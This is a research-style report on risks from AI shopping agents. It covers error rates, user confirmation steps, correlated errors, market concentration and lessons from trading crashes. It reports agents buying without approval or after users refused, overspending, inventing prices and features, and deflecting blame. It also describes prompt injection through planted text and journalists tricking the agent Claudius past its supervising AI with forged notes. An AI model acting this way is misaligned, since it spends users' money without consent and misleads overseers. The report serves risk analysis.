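When shopping agents choose the wrong item, they have often guessed at its features. *Shopping Companion* (2026) sorts 69 failed runs by GPT-5 into types of error. In some, the agent asserted that a product was "pet-safe" or "ultrasonic" after reading little more than its title. In others, it returned several products when the task called for one, or made up a price. The agent only recommended products in these tests, but if it had been able to pay, the same mistakes would have led it to buy the wrong items, in the wrong quantities or at the wrong prices.

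*ShopSimulator* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on purchases without approval. Nearly 80% of the mistakes Claude-4-Sonnet made when it pressed the buy button were purchases made without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly said no. This is a share of its errors, not of all its purchases, and the model is several generations old. Olieslagers and colleagues set three further tasks to test whether agents would spend more than the user had approved. Each of the plain models did so in three of nine runs. With so few runs, the true rate on such tasks could be as high as 66%.

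Even when an agent makes no mistake, it can lead a seller to raise the price by revealing how much the consumer would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers, while a second model read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. When the buying agent had a description of the consumer but no budget figure, each extra dollar of true willingness to pay raised the estimate by a dollar, with an average error of $48 on a range from $50 to $500. The increase was only 21 cents when the agent had a confidential budget figure but no description. A seller could use such estimates to charge more, but the consumer would still have agreed to the price, so the extra cost would not count toward a mass-loss event.

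Duplicate orders and unwanted subscriptions are the least measured mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left paid subscriptions out of ClawBench. Olieslagers and colleagues included them among their 26 shopping errands, along with fees that appear late in checkout and pre-selected add-ons, but published only one combined score. A separate score for subscriptions would be especially useful to forecasters because subscriptions are the most natural way for losses to build up slowly.

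### From wrong carts to unwanted orders

When a user has to approve each purchase, two things must go wrong before money is lost. The agent has to fill the cart wrongly, and the user has to approve it anyway:

harmful error rate = share of wrong carts × share of wrong carts that users miss at the confirmation step

Suppose 10% of carts are wrong and users miss 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 carts, 100 are wrong, and users reject 80 of these and approve 20. The harmful error rate is roughly 2%, or more precisely about 2.2%, because the 80 rejected carts never become orders and only 920 purchases are completed. The difference is small unless a large share of carts is wrong.

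Evidence about the second factor is thin. The best is from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond what the user had requested. Two of the seven were purchases, $12 for travel insurance and $25 for an airport lounge pass.

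Participants who approved every action one at a time accepted unrequested purchases in 34% of cases. A second group, for whom software handled some routine actions and passed on the rest, accepted them in 44% of cases. A third group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, and most chose the rule "ask me". They then accepted 61% of the unrequested purchases that the assistant brought to them. Yan had expected such rules to protect people better.

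The people in the first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. They refused most of the unrequested purchases but approved a third of them, even though each prompt described the action accurately and gave the price.

Real users may be more careful than Yan's participants, because they are spending their own money and $218 for the wrong jacket is easier to notice than $12 for insurance. Some participants may also have approved the insurance deliberately because they thought it was a good idea. But real users will sometimes find mistakes harder to catch, because the agent's description of the purchase will be wrong.

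In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company a web-browsing agent to use for tasks that included putting a pizza in a cart. Nine attempts at the pizza task ran to completion, and only one ended with a wrong cart. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and believed the order was complete because the agent's log listed three items, but the cart held two.

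The researchers then designed a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Better screens may help people check carts faster without helping them catch many more errors, although 12 people are too few to be sure.

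The two factors also affect each other. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were content to check less often when the agent was accurate. If the share of wrong carts falls from 10% to 5% but users then miss 40% of the wrong carts instead of 20%, the harmful error rate stays at 2%.

| Wrong carts | Users miss 5% | Users miss 20% | Users miss 45% | No confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
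| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.45% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 5% | 11% | 25% |

For ordinary orders in late 2026, a reasonable central guess seems to be that agents get 5% of carts wrong and users miss 30% of those wrong carts. The first figure is below the 8% to 13% of runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke a limit, because ordinary orders contain fewer traps. The second is close to what Yan found for people who approve actions one at a time, as users of Muse and ChatGPT Wallet do. Multiplying them gives a harmful error rate of 1.5%. Any rate from 0.3% (2% wrong, 15% missed) to 6% (10% wrong, 60% missed) would fit the evidence.

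Removing the confirmation step would increase harmful errors more than any likely change in the agents would. If 5% of carts are wrong and the step misses 30% of them, the harmful error rate is 1.5%. Without the step, the rate would be 5%, and agents would have to produce 70% fewer wrong carts to bring it back to 1.5%.

### Mistakes on the record

*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the best-known purchase error of 2026. In November, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs in four cartons after an agent turned a photo of a shopping list into a grocery order. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, although the list had no eggs on it. Smith blamed the agent for the delivery, but the agent said it had put the eggs "in the cart you checked out". If that is right, Smith completed the order himself without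 noticing the eggs.

The other case offered no such chance. A woman wanted an agent to suggest a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned, but it bought one, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026). The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and paid with the refund from the first swimsuit. The report is second-hand and gives no technical explanation, so it is unclear whether the agent bypassed a working safeguard or the shop never required confirmation. Olieslagers and colleagues found that no confirmation was required in their invented shops, where a "Buy Now" button placed an order immediately, without a review screen.

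Each of these mistakes affected one household. By early December 2026, no reported purchase error by an AI agent had come close to affecting 10,000 people, the early-warning tier.

Surveys can give a different impression because they measure responses to AI advice. In September, *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported on a survey in which some consumers regretted following an AI's suggestions. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. Rejecting a suggestion costs nothing, and the consumers with regrets had made the purchases themselves, so neither finding shows how often agents fill carts incorrectly.

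The lack of large incidents is weak evidence about the everyday error rate, because most people who receive the wrong item return it without telling a journalist. Stripe's figures imply roughly 92,000 agent orders over the Black Friday weekend. At an error rate of 1.5%, about 1,400 of them would have been unwanted.

A shared fault would change the first factor in the formula. If a faulty update made every cart wrong, the harmful error rate would equal the share of mistakes that users missed. Suppose Muse placed half of those 92,000 orders, each for a different person, and the fault lasted the whole weekend. If users missed 30% of the mistakes, about 14,000 people would have lost money, enough for the early-warning tier. If they missed 20%, about 9,000 would have, just short of that tier. A mass-loss event, with 100,000 victims, would require the fault to reach about 330,000 buyers if users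 missed 30% of the mistakes, or 100,000 if nobody had to approve anything.

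## Why many agents can fail at once

Whether a fault reaches that many buyers depends on how often agents go wrong together, which an error rate doesn't measure. Suppose agents place a million orders in a day and each order has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong orders is 10,000 whether or not the errors have a common cause, but if they do, the number on a bad day can be far higher.

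### What correlation does to a million orders

Let N be the number of orders, p the probability that any one of them is wrong, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between the errors in two orders. If ρ is 0, knowing that one order is wrong doesn't help to predict the other. If ρ is 1, the two are always right together or wrong together. The variance of the number of wrong orders, a measure of how widely it spreads around the average, is:

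variance = Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula adds the contributions of single orders and of pairs. Each of the N orders contributes p(1 − p). Each order also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and every pair contributes ρp(1 − p). A million orders form about a trillion pairs, counting each pair twice, so even a tiny correlation makes the pairs contribute more than the single orders.

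The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the typical distance from the average. For a million orders with independent errors, it is about 100, so the number of wrong orders would be between 9,700 and 10,300 on nearly every day. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, almost as large as the expected number of wrong orders.

| Orders | Expected wrong orders (p = 1%) | Standard deviation if errors are independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
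|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 995 | 995,000 |

If errors are independent, their total number becomes more predictable as orders increase. The standard deviation falls from 10% of the expected number at 10,000 orders to 0.1% at 100 million. With a correlation of 0.01 between errors, it stays near 100% of the expected number however many orders there are, so a card company or insurer can't rely on volume to average out days with many errors.

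The average error rate does not reveal this. Suppose agents get 0.9% of orders wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a shared fault raises the figure to 10.9%. The average is still 1%, and the correlation between errors is exactly 0.01. Anyone who checks on an ordinary day will count about 9,000 errors and find nothing alarming. On the bad day there are 109,000, and the fault causes 100,000 of them. That would be a mass-loss event if each order belonged to a different customer. If errors were independent, a day like that would lie almost a thousand standard deviations above the average and would in practice never happen.

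A much rarer and more severe fault can produce the same correlation. If every order went wrong on one day in 10,000 (about once in 27 years) and 0.99% went wrong on all other days, the average would still be 1% and ρ would still be about 0.01. So a forecaster can't work out how bad the worst day would be from ρ, and needs to estimate how often shared faults occur and how many orders each one affects.

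A short record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Forter began detecting Muse's orders on September 21, 75 days before December 5. If a shared fault had a 1% chance of occurring each day, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none in 75 days.

### Muse's half of the orders

A fault inside one agent can affect only that agent's customers, so the damage depends on its market share. Forter found that Muse placed 53% of agents' orders in the week of November 23, followed by Grok with 19%, ChatGPT with 18%, Instinct with 6%, and ChatGPT Agent and Google with 2% each.

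Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentages. It is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and 1,667 if six companies have equal shares. For these agents it is about 3,540, and for the overlapping week of November 18 to 24 it was about 3,440. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the probability that two random orders came from the same agent, which is 35% here.

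Traffic data show similar concentration. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse sent 59% of the agent requests that reached websites protected by HUMAN Security in October, and that three OpenAI products sent another 30%. HUMAN's competitor DataDome put Muse at 33% of agentic-browser requests in September, but it detected Muse only in the last nine days of that month. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome's count of AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter.

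| Measure | Largest agent | Next largest | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, November 23–29 (Forter) | Muse, 53% | Grok, 19% | 3,540 |
| Requests, October (HUMAN Security) | Muse, 59% | ChatGPT Agent, 16% | About 3,900 |
| Requests, May (HUMAN Security) | Comet, 47% | Atlas, 20% | 3,000–3,200 |

The sources disagree about the agents ranked below Muse. According to Rijo, Anthropic was the only company besides Meta and OpenAI with a meaningful presence in HUMAN's October data, but Grok placed almost a fifth of the orders on Forter's network a few weeks later. HUMAN counted requests while Forter counted orders, and the two companies protect different shops.

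The leader can also change quickly. Perplexity's Comet browser sent 47% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed in May, but only 3.6% in October. The market was highly concentrated in both months, so when a fault occurs, the agent with the most customers may be one that few people have used for long.

Muse also has far more users than buyers. Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents and that about a quarter used them on any given day. If Muse placed half of the 92,000 orders implied by Stripe's figures for the Black Friday weekend, that was 11,500 a day, or one for every 220 daily users. An agent that started buying things nobody had asked for could therefore affect far more people than were shopping. If this happened to just 4% of Muse's daily users, it would affect 100,000 people in a day, though the approval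 step would also have to fail.

Payments are even more concentrated. If all orders by Muse, Grok and Instinct on Forter's network go through Stripe's Link wallet, it handles 78% of agents' orders on that network. That share alone gives a concentration index of about 6,080. ChatGPT's orders use the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI built with Stripe, according to Forrester's *The Race to Agentic Payments in US B2C E-Commerce*. Competing agents may therefore share a fault in another company's software.

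### Different favourites, similar weaknesses

If agents from different companies behaved alike, dividing the market among more of them would offer little protection. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them buy from a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products taken from Amazon, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The prompt asked the agent to choose something good for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges to measure how each affected the choice.

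The models differed in which products they chose most often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, and the other two models chose it in about 25%. All three were more likely to choose products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it.

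All three models reacted to badges in the same direction, but by different amounts. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9% with each. These preferences remained when a plain list of product data replaced the web page, so moving agents from shops' pages to commerce protocols probably won't remove them.

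Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study. The products and prices stayed the same, but the Fitbit Versa's share of choices fell by 25 percentage points, and the toilet paper chosen most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically in early August and late September 2025. Shifts of this size seem to come from updates rather than gradual drift.

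None of these purchases was an error, because the agent had to use its own judgement. When the instructions specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always complied. Shared mistakes are therefore more likely when instructions are vague. They can also occur when the right choice is only slightly better than the alternatives. For example, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the discount was small.

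A change in which products an agent favours could still disturb a market. If agents place 1% of all orders, one agent places half of these, and an update moves a quarter of its purchases in some category to a single product, that product gains 0.125% of the category's sales. This would raise demand by only about 1% for a product that already had 10% of the category, but would more than double it for one that had 0.1%. Obscure products will therefore probably be the first to sell out because of agents.

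In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how easily persuasion sways agents. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials in which an agent chose between two similar products. In some trials, they added a line of text to one product, such as a claim that it was a best seller. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices among the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

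| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added text | Added text, when ratings and prices are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | Not tested |

The claim that a product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, had the largest effect on the models, followed by an offer of a second item free. People may respond less on average partly because they disagree about what matters, so their reactions cancel out. Thirty people are too few to measure the difference between people and models precisely, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the difference is large and appears in models from several companies.

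Agents can behave less alike when users tell them their preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the added text lost nearly all its effect. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge had almost no effect on the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 when the prompt described the user as price-sensitive. Telling the models to ignore a product's position mostly failed. People who give their agents detailed preferences are therefore somewhat less likely to make the same bad purchases as other people, but much of an agent's appeal is not having to give it detailed preferences.

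### The same wrong answers

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues that agents' demand may become more uniform than people's even when the agents use different models, because developers train those models on overlapping data and in similar ways. It also describes the effects on consumer markets as underexplored, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

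*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them, so as agents become more reliable, their remaining errors may become more alike.

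Later studies also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

These numbers do not estimate ρ for shopping. The multiple-choice studies consider only questions that both models got wrong, so they show that models make the same mistake when both fail, but not how often both fail. Forecasting adds another complication, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when something unlikely happens.

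Still, the results cast doubt on the obvious safeguard of having a second model check the cart. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they shared some of their wrong answers. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98% of questions. If an agent gets 5% of carts wrong, an independent checker that misses a tenth of these lets 0.5% of all carts through with a mistake, while a checker that shares 60% of the agent's mistakes lets through at least 3%.

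Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of the agreement was a mistake. A shop whose products every agent overlooked would similarly get no sales from agents.

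The repeated runs by Olieslagers and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how correlated one agent's errors are. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of runs and completed 57% of errands all three times, which implies a correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 between two attempts at the same errand. Two customers who send the same agent to the same confusing checkout page will therefore get the same result about nine times in ten.

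Two customers picked at random seldom need the same page, so the average correlation, ρ, is far lower. If 35% of pairs of orders share an agent, 1% of those pairs also share a checkout page, and errors in pairs that share both have a correlation of 0.8, then ρ is 0.35 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.0028, assuming all other errors are independent. For a million orders with a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 5,300, more than fifty times what it would be if all errors were independent. The 1% share of pairs with the same checkout page is a guess, but correlation would still matter at that scale unless ρ were below about one in a million.

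Errors in agents from one company are strongly correlated when those agents face the same situation. Errors are probably less correlated across companies, but the correlation may still be substantial if the cause is something all the agents read, such as a misleading web page. Spreading customers across agents from more companies would therefore limit the damage from a faulty update much more than the damage from a misleading page.

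### Where a shared fault could start

The shares below are of agents' orders on Forter's network in late November 2026.

| Shared fault | Orders exposed | Chance that users notice before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to Muse | 53% | Good if the mistake is visible on the approval screen |
| Wrong data in a product feed | All agents' orders for that product | Poor, because the screen may repeat the wrong data |
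| Fault in Link | Up to 78% | None if it occurs after approval |
| Fault in OpenAI's or Google's commerce protocol | 18% or 2% | None if it occurs after approval |
| Fake shop | Orders from agents that choose it | Poor, because the product and price look right |
| Planted instruction | Orders from agents that read and follow it | Good if the purchase is unexpected |

A company can change an agent by replacing its model or by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In ACES, adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" made the models three to five times as sensitive to price. A badly worded sentence in a prompt used by millions of people could have an equally large unintended effect.

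At the volumes of late 2026, though, a faulty update would take a long time to cause a mass-loss event. If all 11,500 daily Muse orders went wrong and users missed 30% of the mistakes, there would be about 3,450 victims a day. Reaching 100,000 victims would take 29 days, just within the 30-day window, and would happen only if Meta overlooked the problem the whole time. With ten times as many orders, it would take three days.

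Meta has shown that it can act faster than that. In September, security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer take control of the agent. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Meta fixed the flaw within a day. But Wardle had told the company and the public exactly what was wrong. A rise in unwanted orders would be harder to recognise, particularly because complaints go to several companies.

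Shops may not be able to help much either. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs between July and September carried no verified identity. A shop that receives many strange orders at once may not know that they came from the same agent, and it can't easily block that agent while still serving others.

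An error in a product feed would affect agents from every company. A feed is the data on prices, stock and product features that a shop supplies to other services. If it lists a $90 jacket at $9, agents that compare prices will pick that jacket. In tests by Cherep and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick was 93 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product when ratings were equal. Agents that search widely for bargains are therefore also good at finding pricing errors.

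Whether that costs anyone money depends on the error. If the shop corrects the price at checkout, users can reject the higher total. If the feed gives the wrong size or describes a used phone as new, the approval screen may show the same wrong details. Losses would be limited to sales of the affected products, so a mass-loss event would probably need a fault at a very large shop or in software that many shops use to produce their feeds.

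Payment faults are more dangerous because they can occur after the user has approved the purchase. If a wallet charged every customer twice, even careful shoppers could not have prevented it. Stripe's figures imply about 23,000 agent orders a day over the Black Friday weekend. If all of them had passed through one faulty component, the double charges would have reached 100,000 customers in four to five days, assuming one order per customer. But payment systems have safeguards against repeated requests, such as the idempotency keys that Stripe recommends, and customers can see a double charge on their statements.

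### Fake shops and planted instructions

An attacker can cause a shared fault deliberately, and the experiments suggest that a fake shop could do it. Low prices, high ratings and endorsements are among the strongest influences on agents' choices, and the shop's owner can invent all of them. Even honest sellers can benefit from writing for agents. When Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite product descriptions without making up features, a single rewrite raised sales significantly in a quarter of the tests.

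The effect of rewriting a product description depended on which model was shopping. A new description of one mousepad raised its share of choices by 22 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and by 5 with Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fraudster who can tailor a shop to only one agent would choose the agent with the most customers, so concentrating customers on a few agents makes attacks more attractive as well as more damaging.

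With single-use card numbers, a fake shop can take no more than the amount each user approved. At $218 an order, it would need about 230,000 orders to take $50 million, two and a half times the number of agent orders that Stripe's figures imply for the whole Black Friday weekend. A fake shop could cause many individual losses in 2026, but the market would have to be much larger for it to cause a mass-loss event. AP2's signed carts would not stop a fake shop, because a signature shows that nobody changed the order, not that the seller will deliver it.

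Prompt injection only requires agents to read the planted text, not to buy from the attacker's own shop. In HUMAN's October data, agents requested product and search pages 45 times as often as checkout pages.

Muse has already had a weakness of this general kind. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. Meta had described Muse's design and safeguards in detail on the day it launched, in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). The case involved chats rather than money, but it shows that a hostile page could reach a user's data despite careful design.

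In a trial, Anthropic had an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists twice persuaded Claudius to cut all prices to zero. It also gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt, a loss for its operator rather than for a consumer. A second AI was supposed to supervise Claudius, but the journalists got around it with forged board meeting notes. About 70 people took part, and they were trying to break the system, so the trial shows that such manipulation can work but not how often it would succeed against a shopping agent.

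The number of victims of a planted instruction is the number of agents that read it, multiplied by the share that follow it and the share of users who approve the purchase. If 5% of agents followed it and 30% of users approved, about 6.7 million agents would have to read the text to produce 100,000 victims. That is well over twice the number of people who used Muse on a typical day in October. If half of the agents followed it, about 670,000 would have to read it, or 200,000 if users didn't have to confirm purchases.

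Few web pages attract that many agents in a month, so a mass attack is most likely to happen on large marketplaces and search services, where outsiders can post product listings or reviews. Their operators can remove harmful text for every agent at once, but this only helps if they find it before the agents spend the money.

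## What trading crashes show about shopping agents

Programs that act alike have caused sudden losses in financial markets. In August 2007 many investment funds with similar strategies lost money within the same few days. In May 2010 share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour after one large automated sale. In August 2012 a faulty software installation cost the broker Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. Whether shopping agents could cause similar losses depends on which causes of these crashes also exist in shopping.

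### Funds that sold the same shares

Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to choose investments. The funds hit in August 2007 bought shares that their models ranked highly and sold short those ranked poorly, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides balanced, a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on their returns. But some of the most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% in the first part of that month, and the losses began on two days when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose.

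Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day, it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short those that had done best. The strategy lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, a loss of 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 returns, and regained 5.92% on August 10.

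Their explanation starts with one large fund or trading desk that had to sell in a hurry, perhaps because lenders wanted more collateral after losses on mortgage investments. Its trades moved prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. The losses took those funds past their own risk limits, so they sold the same shares and pushed prices further. When the selling stopped, prices recovered, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound.

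The danger had built up over years. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007. Funds borrowed more to keep their returns up, while investors put new money into the same trades. The simulated strategy had been little affected in August 1998, when Russia's default brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because the evidence is indirect. In a follow-up using transaction data (2011), they traced the selling to two bursts, one lasting 45 minutes on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. They also concluded that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy when others sell, temporarily withdrew money starting on August 8. If they are right, each fund followed a rule that made sense on its own, and no program malfunctioned.

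### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The second case began at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, so selling it protects an investor who owns shares if the market falls. Worries about Europe had already pushed the main share indexes down more than 4% that day, and buyers were scarce.

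The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, described what followed in a joint report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

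Over 13 minutes, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers took. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange reopened with an auction, and prices stabilised almost at once.

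By then the fall had spread to shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, had bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Some market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others left the market. Many had kept stub quotes, which are absurd prices posted only to meet their duty to offer one. Orders to buy or sell at any price reached these quotes, so some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, according to excerpts published by TraderPlanet.

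Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their earlier price. But more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, were made at prices at least 60% away from it. Some came from stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a price falls to a set level. Exchanges later cancelled only the trades that were more than 60% off, so an investor whose $40 share had sold for $17 did not get it back.

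The causes are still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, called the large sale a legitimate hedge and said its own safeguards had worked. It said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, and the CFTC said he was significantly responsible for the imbalance.

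Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days. High-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous three days. The intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the researchers interpret the crash as the result of selling that overwhelmed firms able to take on only limited risk. This fits most of the rival accounts, since a seller with under 9% of the volume could hardly have caused such a fall if enough buyers had stayed.

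### Knight Capital's old code

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's own code, a piece called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares as they traded, so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

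In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

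Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Its system had sent staff 97 automatic emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those too.

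Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. A monitoring screen showed the growing position but not the limit, and it raised no alarm. Knight's checks on individual customers' orders could not catch the fault because it occurred after those checks.

Knight bore the losses rather than its customers, but its trading gave some other investors worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave some better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and prices moved more than 10%.

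### What regulators changed

After the flash crash, exchanges began to pause trading in individual stocks. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes the first version, a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 stocks had fallen that far on May 6. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, already existed, but none triggered that day, according to passages of the joint report quoted by Benzinga.

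In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would exceed preset limits on each customer's total exposure or the broker's own. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an abnormal price or size, and their chief executives must certify the controls every year. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

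Neither safeguard ended such incidents. Prices of US government bonds jumped and fell back within minutes in October 2014, and in August 2015 many exchange-traded funds sold for far less than the shares they held. Pauses can also make a crash worse when each firm decides for itself when to pause. The regulators found that many traders had their own automatic pauses in 2010, and that a crisis can develop if many traders withdraw at once. Shops that block agents create a mild version of this problem. If several large retailers blocked them on the same day, the agents would send their orders to the remaining shops and could buy all their stock.

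### How a shop differs from an exchange

Five factors recur in the three cases: speed, similar rules, feedback through price, buyers or sellers who disappear, and the lack of a stopping mechanism. Only similar rules are clearly present with shopping agents. Rival funds in 2007 overlapped because their methods were similar, whereas millions of people who use the same shopping agent all rely on one method.

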